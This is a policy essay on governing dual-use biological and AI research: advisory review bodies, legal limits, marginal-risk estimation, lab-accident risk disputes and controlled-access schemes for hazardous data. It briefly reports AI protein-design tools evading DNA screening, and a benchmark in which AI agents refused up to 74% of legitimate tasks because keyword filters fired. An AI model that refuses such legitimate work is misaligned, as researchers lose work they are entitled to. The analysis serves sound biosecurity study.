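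Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as potentially dangerous can't go ahead until the review body and the agencies' guidance are in place. Although the body is only advisory, a delay in setting it up can therefore block research as effectively as a veto, and there is no decision for anyone to challenge.

Federal law requires the NSABB to exist, but its charter expires two years after filing unless someone renews it. The last charter was filed on April 7, 2024, and in September 2026 the board's page showed no renewal. The page listed five voting members and 11 non-voting officials. The board's most recent meeting was in November 2024. Three members would be enough for a quorum, compared with the 18 who voted on Fouchier's paper.

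The board also had an unfinished assignment on AI, which was to advise the government on how to assess and reduce the risks of biological design models and datasets, including whether to release them or provide controlled access. The board's page lists no report on this, and its latest report dates from March 2023. The assignment was meant to support the 2024 policy, which the government has since replaced. Under the new policy, the White House science office will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, so the task is moving from outside experts to officials.

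The United States may therefore have no federal board ready to review another case like the H5N1 papers. If the NSABB had a valid charter, the health secretary could still ask it to examine a manuscript, since its duties include any biosecurity issue the secretary refers to it. But the board would first need more members to cover the necessary fields.

### The microbiologists' objection and the government's reply

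The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objects mainly to the new policy's ban. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes ASM's statement that the policy defines several categories of research broadly, and that shutting them down would impede the country's ability to address infectious diseases and respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, ASM's chief strategy officer, welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to American standards, but argued that the government should invest in safer facilities and training at home.

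The U.S. government argues that some experiments are too dangerous to justify under any safeguards. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, NIH director Bhattacharya (2026) presents the policy as the first explicit government-wide ban on dangerous gain-of-function research. He also promises "independent, top-down assessments" of projects that may make biological agents more harmful. HHS notes that the policy exempts essential medical products, including those that protect against biological weapons.

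The evidence does not clearly favour either side. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed, seven said this kind of research had advanced scientific knowledge, and seven said it posed safety or security risks. They split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the published sources GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely resulted from it, although one raised the possibility that the COVID-19 pandemic had. GAO chose the eight experts for their range of views, so their answers can't show what most experts think, but they do show that informed people disagree about the benefits as well as the risks.

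The ban also limits the ITPRB, which reviews potentially dangerous projects to make sure they do not meet the definition of dangerous research. If a project does meet it, the government can't fund the project, even if the reviewers think the experiment is worth doing. Reviewers have some room for judgement, because the policy requires them to weigh possible medical benefits against the harm to society. But ASM's concern about broad definitions matters more than it would if reviewers could approve a dangerous project for a good enough reason.

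### Advisory, binding and voluntary review

A funding agency can reject the ITPRB's recommendation, and the policy does not require it to explain why. But if the agency writes the ITPRB's changes to the experiment into the terms of a grant, the researcher must follow them or risk losing the money. Institutions must also accept that compliance affects the government's decision to pay them, which could expose them to legal action under the law against false claims.

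The *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Rand Paul, would create a stronger body, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. An agency could not simply override the board's refusal. Because a law would establish the board, a president could not replace it by issuing a new policy.

A Senate committee sent the bill to the full Senate without amendment on September 17, 2025. The July 2026 policy does not mention the proposed board, and there is no sign that the bill has become law. Paul introduced an earlier version in 2024. If the current bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

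Making the board's decisions binding would fix only some of the problems with P3CO. The funder could no longer ignore a decision it disliked, but someone would still have to refer the right cases to the board. A mistaken refusal would also be harder to reverse. Because the board would control only federal funding, it could not stop a privately funded experiment or the publication of a finished paper. The White House concedes that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research, whoever funds it, would require further legislation.

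American cryptographers tried a voluntary form of review in 1981. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, feared that academic work on encryption would harm national security. A study group convened by the American Council on Education proposed that researchers send relevant papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. This avoided a legal fight over censorship and gave the papers to reviewers who knew how an adversary might use them.

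The NSA was an expert reviewer, but it had an interest in secrecy because strong public encryption made other people's messages harder for it to read, whereas NIH, as a funder of research, has an interest in letting projects proceed. The NSA's review was also voluntary. Voluntary review can be useful when most researchers trust the reviewer and want advice, but it can't restrain an author determined to publish.

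### What the law allows a government to withhold

In the United States, the main obstacle to compulsory review of papers is the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, in which the government blocks publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025) explain in *Governing AI R&D* that to justify it, the government must normally show that publication would pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think a law allowing officials to classify AI research would face this test, because courts have long protected academic freedom and would probably give commercial research at least some protection.

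Few cases would pass this test. Most of the NSABB concluded in March 2012 that Fouchier's revised paper would not immediately enable an attack, so a court would probably have refused a government request to suppress it. Nuclear weapons have been an exception, at least temporarily. In 1979 a federal judge blocked *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb for about six months, but the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, and no higher court decided whether the order was constitutional.

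Model weights may have less protection than papers. Mark and Scher rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who developed an encryption algorithm called Snuffle as an academic project in the 1990s. The government required a licence to export it, and Bernstein argued that this prevented him from teaching and publishing his work. A federal district court agreed that his software was a form of speech. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which computers run.

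Mark and Scher think a model's weights are more like object code, because people don't use trillions of parameters to explain ideas to each other, and the weights mainly determine how a computer responds to an input. Training algorithms are different because engineers write, read and discuss them. If this reasoning is right, a government might be able to stop a company from releasing a model's weights but not be able to stop a researcher from publishing the method used to train it.

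The status of weights remains unsettled, however. The Bernstein decision is not binding precedent, and other appeals courts have held that code can be both functional and expressive. A language model's function is to produce language, so a developer could argue that its functional and expressive parts are inseparable. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects text people create with a model, and that readers have a right to receive it. Because they also support restricting dangerous models, a developer's lawyers would give these arguments more weight than they do.

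Even if weights count as speech, Mark and Scher expect courts to be more willing to accept a licensing system with clear procedures for AI models than a ban on publishing research. But they think only Congress could authorise one. Under the US major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A president could therefore create an advisory body by policy and attach conditions to federal grants, but would probably need a new law to give the body binding power over private AI releases. Mark and Scher also warn that the procedures agencies must follow to write rules may be too slow for AI.

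The United States already has export controls like those the Dutch government applied to Fouchier's paper, and the July 2026 policy leaves them unchanged. The Bernstein case shows that these controls can also conflict with the First Amendment when they restrict academic publication. American export rules generally exempt information that is freely available to the public, so redacting the H5N1 papers created an export problem that publishing them in full did not.

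The same exemption limits what export controls can do about AI models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but exempting weights that developers had published openly. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule. Under a rule like this, a company would need a licence to send its weights privately to a foreign laboratory but could post them online without one.

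## Weighing release against the alternatives

A review body has to choose between full release, redaction, controlled access and refusal. The choice depends on who could misuse the work, how much it would add to what they can already do, how much harm they could cause, who would benefit from release, and how soon somebody else will find the same thing. Reviewers nearly always have to estimate these factors.

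### What reviewers have to estimate

Information alone rarely does harm. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) describe a chain in which a person who intends harm needs an idea, then biological data, then a live agent, which they must test and spread. Written information helps mostly with the early steps, and the paper cites estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the skills and materials for the later ones. Publishing work that only those people could use does not increase the number of potential attackers, but releasing a product that replaces the missing skill could add many. Reviewers therefore need to know which step the work makes easier and whether that step was what had stopped people.

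The size of the harm can be as uncertain as its probability. A new flu strain might kill 1% or 60% of the people it infects, and nobody can measure the rate in advance.

Benefits are even harder to count. Selgelid (2016) reports in *Gain-of-Function Research* that Gryphon Scientific, the consulting firm NIH hired to assess this research, decided to describe some benefits in words because it lacked the data to quantify them. Reviewers can't subtract a numerical risk estimate from a benefit described in words. Benefits and risks may also fall on different people. Selgelid quotes the law professor Alta Charo, who expects the benefits to go disproportionately to people in wealthier countries, though a pandemic would reach everyone.

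Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) argue in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* that reviewers deciding whether to fund an experiment should compare it with whatever else the same money could buy. That comparison does not help once the experiment is over. Reviewers of a finished paper should instead ask what its readers would lose if they received a redacted version or had to apply for the full one.

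The last thing to estimate is how long the findings would stay secret if withheld. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that Fouchier and Kawaoka did different experiments and reached the same general conclusion at about the same time. A third team might soon have done the same. If a rival will publish in a year, withholding prevents only a year of misuse and loses only a year of benefit. Because the harm avoided and the benefit lost both shrink, the better option may stay the same, although people often treat likely rediscovery as a reason to publish. A rival close to publishing mainly makes it harder to justify spending money on an access scheme that will soon be pointless.

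### Marginal risk and total risk

Total risk is the expected harm if a team releases its work. Marginal risk is that harm minus the expected harm if the team withholds the work. If an attack has a 1% chance of happening while the work is private and a 1.2% chance once it is public, the total risk is 1.2% and the marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. Only the marginal risk counts against release, because the other 1% would remain even if the team withheld the work.

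A release can add little marginal risk even when the total risk is high. OpenAI's gpt-oss model added little marginal risk on the company's biology test because similar models were already available. But *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports that the best models scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If the test measures anything dangerous, the total risk was already concerning, and withholding one more model would not have reduced it much.

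To measure marginal risk, a study needs a comparison group. Peppin and colleagues describe an early experiment in which students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The researchers concluded that such models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but nobody had tried the same task with only the internet, so the experiment couldn't have measured marginal risk however many students took part. When RAND ran a version with 45 people and an internet-only group, the plans made with a chatbot did not score significantly higher. However, RAND tested models that are now long out of date, and a study of 45 people can easily miss a real difference.

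*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found in early 2024 that past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk for most kinds of misuse. It proposed a six-step method, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises: specify the threat, estimate the existing risk, examine the existing defences, present evidence of the marginal risk, assess how hard that risk would be to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with what is already available.

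The comparison also has a loophole, because each release becomes part of what is "already available" when the next one is reviewed. Five releases that each add 0.3 percentage points might all pass, although together they add 1.5 points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open-weight release against the one before. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises the same worry under its usual name, the boiling frog, and adds that AI companies don't share a common baseline. European transport regulators use a similar test, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as existing ones, but their baseline is fairly stable.

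Fixing the baseline at some past date closes the loophole, but reviewers would then refuse things that anyone can already download. A body could instead use the current baseline for each decision and publish a running total of the risk it has allowed. If the total climbs too high, refusing the next release may do little good, and better defences may be needed instead. The *International AI Safety Report* points out that stronger defences can keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

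### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a successful misuse would do 10,000 units of harm and full release would bring 100 units of benefit. Let p be the added chance of misuse under full release. Redaction halves that added chance and keeps 60 units of benefit. Controlled access cuts it by 80% and keeps 70 units. Refusal brings no benefit and adds no risk.

| Option | Net value | p = 0.1% | p = 0.5% | p = 1% | p = 5% |
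|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 100 − 10,000p | 90 | 50 | 0 | −400 |
| Redaction | 60 − 5,000p | 55 | 35 | 10 | −190 |
| Controlled access | 70 − 2,000p | 68 | 60 | 50 | −30 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Full release is best when p is below 0.375%, the point where its net benefit (100 − 10,000p) equals that of controlled access (70 − 2,000p). Controlled access is best from there to 3.5%, and refusal is best above that. Redaction is never the best option, because controlled access keeps more of the benefit and removes more of the risk.

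If nobody can run an access scheme, full release is best up to 0.8%, redaction is best between 0.8% and 1.2%, and refusal is best above that. Even at 1%, the middle of its range, redaction is worth only 10 units, whereas controlled access would have been worth 50. If redaction is also impossible, as it was for the NSABB by March 2012, the best choice switches from release to refusal at 1%.

Redaction does poorly here because the deleted details are nearly as useful to honest readers as to attackers. If honest readers hardly needed those details, and redaction kept 90 units of benefit, redaction would be better than both full release and refusal from 0.2% to 1.8%. So before recommending redaction, a body should ask the people who would use the work how they would use the deleted details.

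Reviewers don't need an exact value of p, only to know which side of a threshold it falls on. But the thresholds depend on how much harm a misuse would do. If it would do 100,000 units of harm instead of 10,000, full release stops being the best option when p reaches 0.0375%. Reviewers also need to say what period p covers. An added risk of 0.02% a year looks safely low, but over 20 years it comes to 0.4%, which is above the original threshold. Lipsitch and Inglesby make the same point about published methods.

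### Two estimates of the same laboratory risk

The best-documented dispute over a probability of this kind is about the chance that a laboratory worker catches an engineered flu virus and starts a pandemic. Because the estimates are for accidents rather than publication, nobody can apply them directly to a decision about a paper. But the dispute shows how widely informed people can disagree, even with records to work from.

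In October 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. Lipsitch and Inglesby defended the pause with a calculation. US records showed four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, or about 0.2% per laboratory-year. In models, such an infection had a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

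One published estimate of the expected toll is 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. The calculation seems to contain a slip, because it gives 2 million deaths for the mildest pandemic, but its inputs (24% of 7 billion people infected, 1% of them dying) come to about 17 million. The low estimate of 2,000 is based on the 17 million figure.

In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Fouchier started from the same US records and concluded that an infection in his laboratory would spread to other people "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". The top of his range is about 40 million times lower than the top of the earlier one. The gap comes from seven adjustments, all of which Lipsitch and Inglesby dispute in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015).

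| Fouchier's adjustment | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Count only viral infections, of which the US records show none, and count per worker | about 14 | No recorded cases doesn't mean no risk, and other countries have had viral infections |
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | about 3 | The 0.2% rate already reflects vaccination for many pathogens |
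| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | The drugs may not work on the altered virus, or the accident may happen elsewhere |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | The true factor is probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine of exposed staff | 100 | It fails if nobody notices the infection |
| Ferret-adapted virus spreads less well in people | 2 | The researchers had justified the work by its relevance to people |

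Fouchier took the vaccine and drug figures from published studies, but he assumed the factor of 10 for his laboratory's other precautions and said nobody had measured their effect. Lipsitch and Inglesby agreed that such precautions deserve some credit, but wanted impartial assessors to decide how much. Their own starting figure is also crude, since it comes from many kinds of laboratory and the four infections weren't viral. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (2013) adds that none of the 11 infections US laboratories reported from 2004 to 2010, at any containment level, spread to a second person.

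The statistics support Lipsitch and Inglesby on the first adjustment. When an event hasn't happened in n trials, a standard rule puts the upper limit on its rate at about 3/n. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, that limit is 0.15% a year, only slightly below the 0.2% they started with.

A bigger weakness in Fouchier's estimate is that he multiplies the effects of the safeguards as if they failed independently. He calculates that antivirals and quarantine together cut the risk 500-fold, but both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, they could cut the risk by no more than tenfold. Most of the safeguards would also fail together if staff moved dangerous material out of containment because they believed it was harmless, as happened in three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention cited by Lipsitch and Inglesby.

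Both sides also risked using an assumption only where it helped them. If the ferret viruses spread poorly in people, the experiments are safer, but the mutations they identify are also a worse guide to natural pandemics. Lipsitch and Inglesby suppose that only a quarter of such viruses are dangerous to people. The risk would then fall to a quarter of their original estimate, which they still consider high, and officials watching for the same mutations in the wild would follow the wrong strain three times out of four. Imperiale and Casadevall had made the reverse point, that anyone who doubts the benefits because ferrets aren't people must doubt the risks too. A review body should require both sides to apply the same assumptions to the risks and the benefits.

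Neither side was neutral. Fouchier declared that he worked in the field with EU and NIH funding and was an inventor on a flu-related patent, and Lipsitch had argued publicly against the experiments. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) reports that Gryphon Scientific's official assessment put the chance of an accident in US research of this kind causing a global pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. The top of that range is 50 times the bottom. Because the estimate covers the whole country rather than one laboratory, it suggests a lower risk than Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but still a far higher one than Fouchier's. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017), Ritterson and Casagrande of Gryphon later called for more basic research on how laboratory accidents happen.

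The disagreement matters more when many laboratories do the work. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (2026) counts 14 laboratories that were studying bird flu viruses modified to spread through the air between mammals as of 2017. Lipsitch and Inglesby's range implies a 1.4% to 13% chance that at least one of them would start a pandemic over ten years. If they were all as safe as Fouchier says his is, the chance would be less than one in 100 million.

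Estimates of the risk from publication are likely to be less reliable than those for laboratory accidents. Laboratories keep some record of infections, but almost nobody has a record of people who read a paper, considered an attack and gave up. Lipsitch and Inglesby treated misuse of published methods as a separate risk, did not calculate it, and asked for a panel of experts to study it. Gryphon judged deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents, but Selgelid doubts that anyone can predict malicious use with any confidence.

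### Who has to prove what

Suppose a review body can only narrow p to between 0.01% and 1%. In the worked example, values below 0.375% favour full release and higher values favour controlled access, so the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. The body restricts the work if the authors must show that p is below 0.375%, but the work is released in full if the body must show that p is above it, because the evidence can't establish either.

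The NSABB's presumption of openness put the burden of proof on those who wanted to restrict a paper. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Lipsitch and Alison Galvani put it on the researchers, who would have to show that an experiment's benefits outweigh its risks and that no safer method could provide them. For AI, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) tells developers who plan to publish a model's weights to offer restricted access first, and to go further only once they are sufficiently confident that they can manage the risks.

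*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) points out that developers know more about their products and know it sooner, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on them. But they also have an interest in the answer, and a large company can afford studies that a university group can't. Nobody can prove that a paper will never help an attacker, so a strict enough burden amounts to a ban. A review body should therefore say beforehand how much proof it requires. Authors can at least argue about a demand to "show that p is probably below 0.375%", unlike a demand to "show that it is safe".

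### Worst-case rules

The maximin rule also avoids relying on p, by ignoring it and choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Selgelid uses a hypothetical choice about H5N1 research to show how this rule can conflict with expected value. Not doing the research leads to 10 million expected deaths, all from a natural pandemic. Doing it leads to 9.66 million, because better control measures save more people than accidents and attacks kill, but it carries a small chance of a pandemic that kills 2.5 billion. Maximin therefore rules out the research, even though expected value favours it.

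Many people will prefer maximin here. Selgelid compares the choice to a die roll that pays $20,001 on any number but six and costs $100,000 on a six. The player gains 83 cents on average, yet hardly anyone would risk a house on it. The expected-value answer would also reverse if the accident and misuse risks in his example were just 13% higher.

Maximin doesn't account for how unlikely the worst case is or what would be lost by avoiding it. In the worked example, every option except refusal could end in the full 10,000 units of harm, so maximin would require refusal even if p were one in a billion. A strict precautionary rule, which forbids anything that might cause serious harm, is no better. Selgelid cites Cass Sunstein's objection that such a rule forbids every option, because inaction can be disastrous too. Withholding flu research, for example, might leave the world less ready for a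 natural pandemic. Sunstein's milder rule applies only to catastrophes that are likely enough to take seriously, but applying it again requires someone to estimate the likelihood.

A less drastic rule is to choose the option that would fall least short of the best choice if p turned out to be at the wrong end of its range. If p could be anywhere from 0.03% to 3%, full release could fall short by 210 units, redaction by 100, refusal by 97 and controlled access by only 28. That is a strong argument for having an access scheme ready. But the result depends on the range, which is a guess. If p could be as high as 10%, controlled access could fall short by 130, and refusal would be the safer choice.

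### Asking experts and recording dissent

A body can also try to improve its estimates through structured elicitation. Each expert privately gives a probability and a range, then sees the others' reasons and revises, and someone combines the revised answers. This limits the influence of the most senior or loudest person. It can't supply missing data, though, and experts who have never seen an attack have had no chance to learn from their errors.

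The method of combining experts' estimates can decide the case. If one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%, the ordinary average is about 0.5%, which favours controlled access. The geometric mean, which some analysts prefer for numbers of very different sizes, is 0.1% and favours full release. If both experts are equally likely to be correct, the ordinary average is the right one for this decision, because expected harm rises in proportion to p. Low estimates therefore offer less reassurance than they seem to. A reviewer who gave a 90% chance to Fouchier's figure and 10% to Lipsitch and Inglesby's would still have to plan for a tenth of the risk that Lipsitch and Inglesby calculated.

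Some disagreements will remain under any procedure, because they are about how to weigh risks and benefits rather than how likely they are. *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* divides risk assessment into identifying the risks and benefits, estimating their likelihood, and weighing them, and it treats the last step as an ethical judgement. Selgelid thinks that in a democracy this judgement should reflect how much risk the public is willing to take, which a panel of virologists has no special ability to know.

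A vote count doesn't show why members disagreed. If each member writes down a range for p, a figure for the harm and a value for the benefit before the vote, the body can see whether they disagree about the facts or about how much risk is acceptable. It can commission a study or call another witness to address a disagreement about the facts, but more evidence won't help with a disagreement about acceptable risk, and the members might as well vote. Recording dissent doesn't settle the disagreement, however, and it may make members more cautious for fear of blame. Parts of the record may also have to stay confidential.

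## Running a restriction: controlled access, expiry and appeal

Controlled access was the best option over much of the range in the worked example, but the example assumed that somebody would run it. In 2012 nobody could run such a system, and the NSABB's plan to redact the H5N1 papers failed. A body that votes to restrict research needs a custodian to hold the material, rules for vetting applicants, security for every copy and a budget. It also needs a date for reconsidering the decision and a way for authors and applicants to object.

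### The protein-design data held by IBBIS

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders against the sequences of known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers began a confidential project to test whether AI protein-design tools could rewrite a dangerous protein so that the software no longer recognised it. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that the tools could, in tests the team ran entirely on computers.

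The team treated the problem as a security researcher would treat an unpatched bug. It worked confidentially with outside partners for ten months. DNA-synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers helped create and distribute patches for the screening software. The paper appeared in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after the patches were in wide use.

After patching, the team still had to decide how much to publish, because the methods and test data might help somebody find the next gap. It consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who disagreed. Some wanted full transparency so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The team published the paper and gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit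 in Geneva.

IBBIS holds the material in several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software itself. Applicants must give their identity, affiliation and what they intend to do. A committee of biosecurity experts then judges whether the applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant research. Before they receive anything, successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material.

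The scheme also provides for opening the material once the risks subside, and for another trusted organisation to take over if IBBIS can't continue. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storage and distribution in perpetuity. Microsoft believes the scheme was the first case of a leading journal formally endorsing tiered access to hazardous information.

This was a much easier case than H5N1. The authors wanted the restriction and could pay for it, no government had to decide which foreign laboratories were legitimate, and no health ministry was waiting for the data during an outbreak. The scheme shows that willing authors with money can set up controlled access. A review body would find it harder to impose a restriction on unwilling authors, or on a university laboratory with no budget for it.

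It is also unclear how well the scheme works, because Microsoft's account gives no figures for applications, refusals or waiting times and doesn't name the committee's members. Tessa Alexanian, an IBBIS employee, co-authored the *Science* paper. Her expertise is useful to a custodian, but an author shouldn't help decide whether a critic of the paper gets the data needed to check it. IBBIS could keep authors out of those decisions and publish yearly totals of applications and refusals without revealing anything hazardous.

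The arrangement already covers another paper. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) gave the patched software a harder test and again withheld the supplementary data, which other researchers can request through IBBIS.

### Deciding who gets in

Smaller restrictions of this kind are now fairly common. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) presents 107 tasks that test whether AI agents refuse dangerous biological work. Of these, 46 contain a hazard concealed in a realistic request, and the other 61 are legitimate analyses adapted from published research. The team published two example tasks but restricts access to the full set, which it calls accepted practice in biosecurity research.

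The restriction may be broader than necessary. The 61 legitimate tasks come from papers anyone can read, so publishing more of them would probably add little risk of misuse. They might also be kept private because developers could train their models on public tasks and spoil the test. A custodian should know whether a restriction is meant to keep tasks from AI developers for this reason or to keep concealed hazards from attackers, because the purpose affects whom to admit.

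Affiliation is the easiest to check, but it is weak evidence of an applicant's intentions. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory, who died before any trial. An affiliation check would have approved him, and it would reject an honest researcher between jobs. Applicants can easily invent a purpose, but an expert can at least ask whether the project makes sense and whether it needs the most sensitive tier.

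Biohub's *Request for Research Access* (2026), a form for scientists who want to use restricted keywords or sequences on its biology platform, says approval may take up to 30 days. Automated vetting would be faster, but the benchmark results give a reason to be careful with it. Across 16 combinations of AI model and supporting software, systems refused between 7% and 74% of the legitimate tasks and between 1% and 62% of those with a concealed hazard. Most combinations refused legitimate tasks more often than hazardous ones. The main cause seems to have been filters that reacted to alarming words, while the real hazards were in attached data files. A custodian that screened applications by keyword could make the same mistake, rejecting vaccine researchers and admitting applicants who lie carefully about their purpose.

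NIH has long used committees of its employees to screen requests for human genetic data, mainly to protect privacy. The committees can take months to decide, and scientists have complained that some decisions look arbitrary or seem intended to block unpopular lines of research.

Applicants also pay for security. USC's *NIH Controlled Access Data Repositories* (2026), a guide for the university's researchers, says that anyone who wants data from NIH's 43 controlled repositories must first meet a standard with more than 110 security controls. It advises researchers to include the expense in their grant proposals. FABBS (2026), a federation of behavioural and brain science associations, objected that NIH's draft policy treats all types of controlled data alike, although few NIH-funded datasets are sensitive enough to raise national security concerns. It asked for tiers of controls matched to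 the threat.

### Five levels for pathogen data

The tiers for biological data would have to be built almost from nothing. US law controls who may possess the most dangerous pathogens, but the programme responsible does not cover access to their genetic sequences (Judd, 2026). Federal sequence databases belong to several agencies, each with its own rules.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) addresses part of this gap by proposing a system that would sort newly created data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), according to what an AI model could learn from the data.

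| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Anyone |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users whose activity the provider logs and limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity |
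| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and virulence, in virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for the particular use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than natural strains, in families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who have passed screening beforehand |

The argument for guarding data is that models' abilities seem to depend on it. The developers of two biological AI models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did poorly on tasks about those viruses. Some of the people behind the proposal then trained Evo 2 further on viruses that infect people, and it improved. If access to the most informative data stays controlled, a developer can release a model openly with less worry that someone will restore the missing ability.

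The sequences added in that experiment already existed, however, and the proposal covers only new data, so putting new sequences in BDL-1 may achieve little while millions of similar ones remain public. The higher levels are more promising because they cover data from experiments that link a genetic change to its effect, and those experiments are costly to repeat. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that such data matters most, but concede that some models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will do. They describe the levels as hypotheses to test. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also considers it an open question whether controls can be limited to human pathogens or must extend further.

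The scientist leading a project would assign the data a level before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would check that level by a guaranteed deadline, and a new Pathogen Data Board would review the most worrying experiments itself. Congress would create the board, whose members would be experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The board's rules would apply to private companies as well as researchers with federal grants. They would specify virus families, types of data and quantities so that different committees classify the same dataset in the same way.

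Bloomfield and colleagues reject what they call "end-to-end self-regulation". NIH has usually written the rules for the research it funds and left university committees to apply them. This protects academic freedom and keeps politicians out, but it gives too much authority to people who aren't objective enough about the risk. They propose an arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor their patron. Researchers would classify their own data first, but a committee would check every classification, not just a sample.

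The fallback plan, in which agencies such as NIH would write the first rules if Congress doesn't act, is weaker because a funder would again be regulating its own grantees. Bloomfield and colleagues accept this as a temporary measure, but the biosafety rules that NIH wrote in the 1970s still apply only to institutions that take its money.

### Computational work under the 2026 policy

The US policy of July 2026 doesn't apply to most of this area, because it exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents. The exemption doesn't cover work that involves an "entity of concern". Under the United States Government's definition, this means work done in a listed country, or done outside the United States by a listed institution or person. Federal agencies are supposed to update the list at least once a year. Because the exemption depends on who does the work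 and where, a hazardous design tool from an American university can be exempt, while a harmless one built with a listed partner can't get federal money.

The policy exempts a design until somebody plans to make the agent. This is sensible if the danger comes from laboratory work, but it doesn't help when the design itself is dangerous, because somebody else could download it and make the agent. The exemption also fits awkwardly with the policy's own definition of serious harm to society, which "could include an information hazard".

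Microsoft's study was purely computational, so a similar project could proceed under this policy without a federal body deciding what to withhold. Institutions are supposed to avoid releasing information that compromises national security, but the policy doesn't designate a custodian for withheld material or set a procedure for sharing it. Researchers would have to make their own arrangements, as Microsoft did.

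NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) discusses tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. These predictions can guide vaccine development but might also help somebody design a worse virus. An academic laboratory that built such a tool would still have little reason to restrict it. Posting the code earns credit and costs almost nothing, while a restricted service needs staff for years and may count for little when the laboratory's members apply for jobs.

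### Keeping copies from spreading

A controlled-access scheme can fail even if it admits only trustworthy people, because each user who receives a copy adds to the chance of a leak. If each user has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance per year of losing control of the material, through theft, carelessness or a grudge, the chance of at least one leak over ten years is about 10% with ten users and 63% with a hundred.

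A non-disclosure agreement lets the custodian sue or exclude whoever broke it, but it can't undo the leak. Technical measures can help identify a leaker. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends that platforms for high-risk data keep audit trails. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest hidden marks that differ from copy to copy, and decoy records that no honest project would need. But marks may not survive editing, and a malicious user might plant them to frame somebody else.

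A safer approach is to keep the data on the custodian's computers instead of handing out copies. In a trusted research environment, users run their code on those computers and take away only results that have passed a check. England's OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse health records this way. For the most hazardous pathogen data, Bloomfield and colleagues would also stop users from taking away the weights of any model they had trained on it, since the model may contain much of what could be learned from the data.

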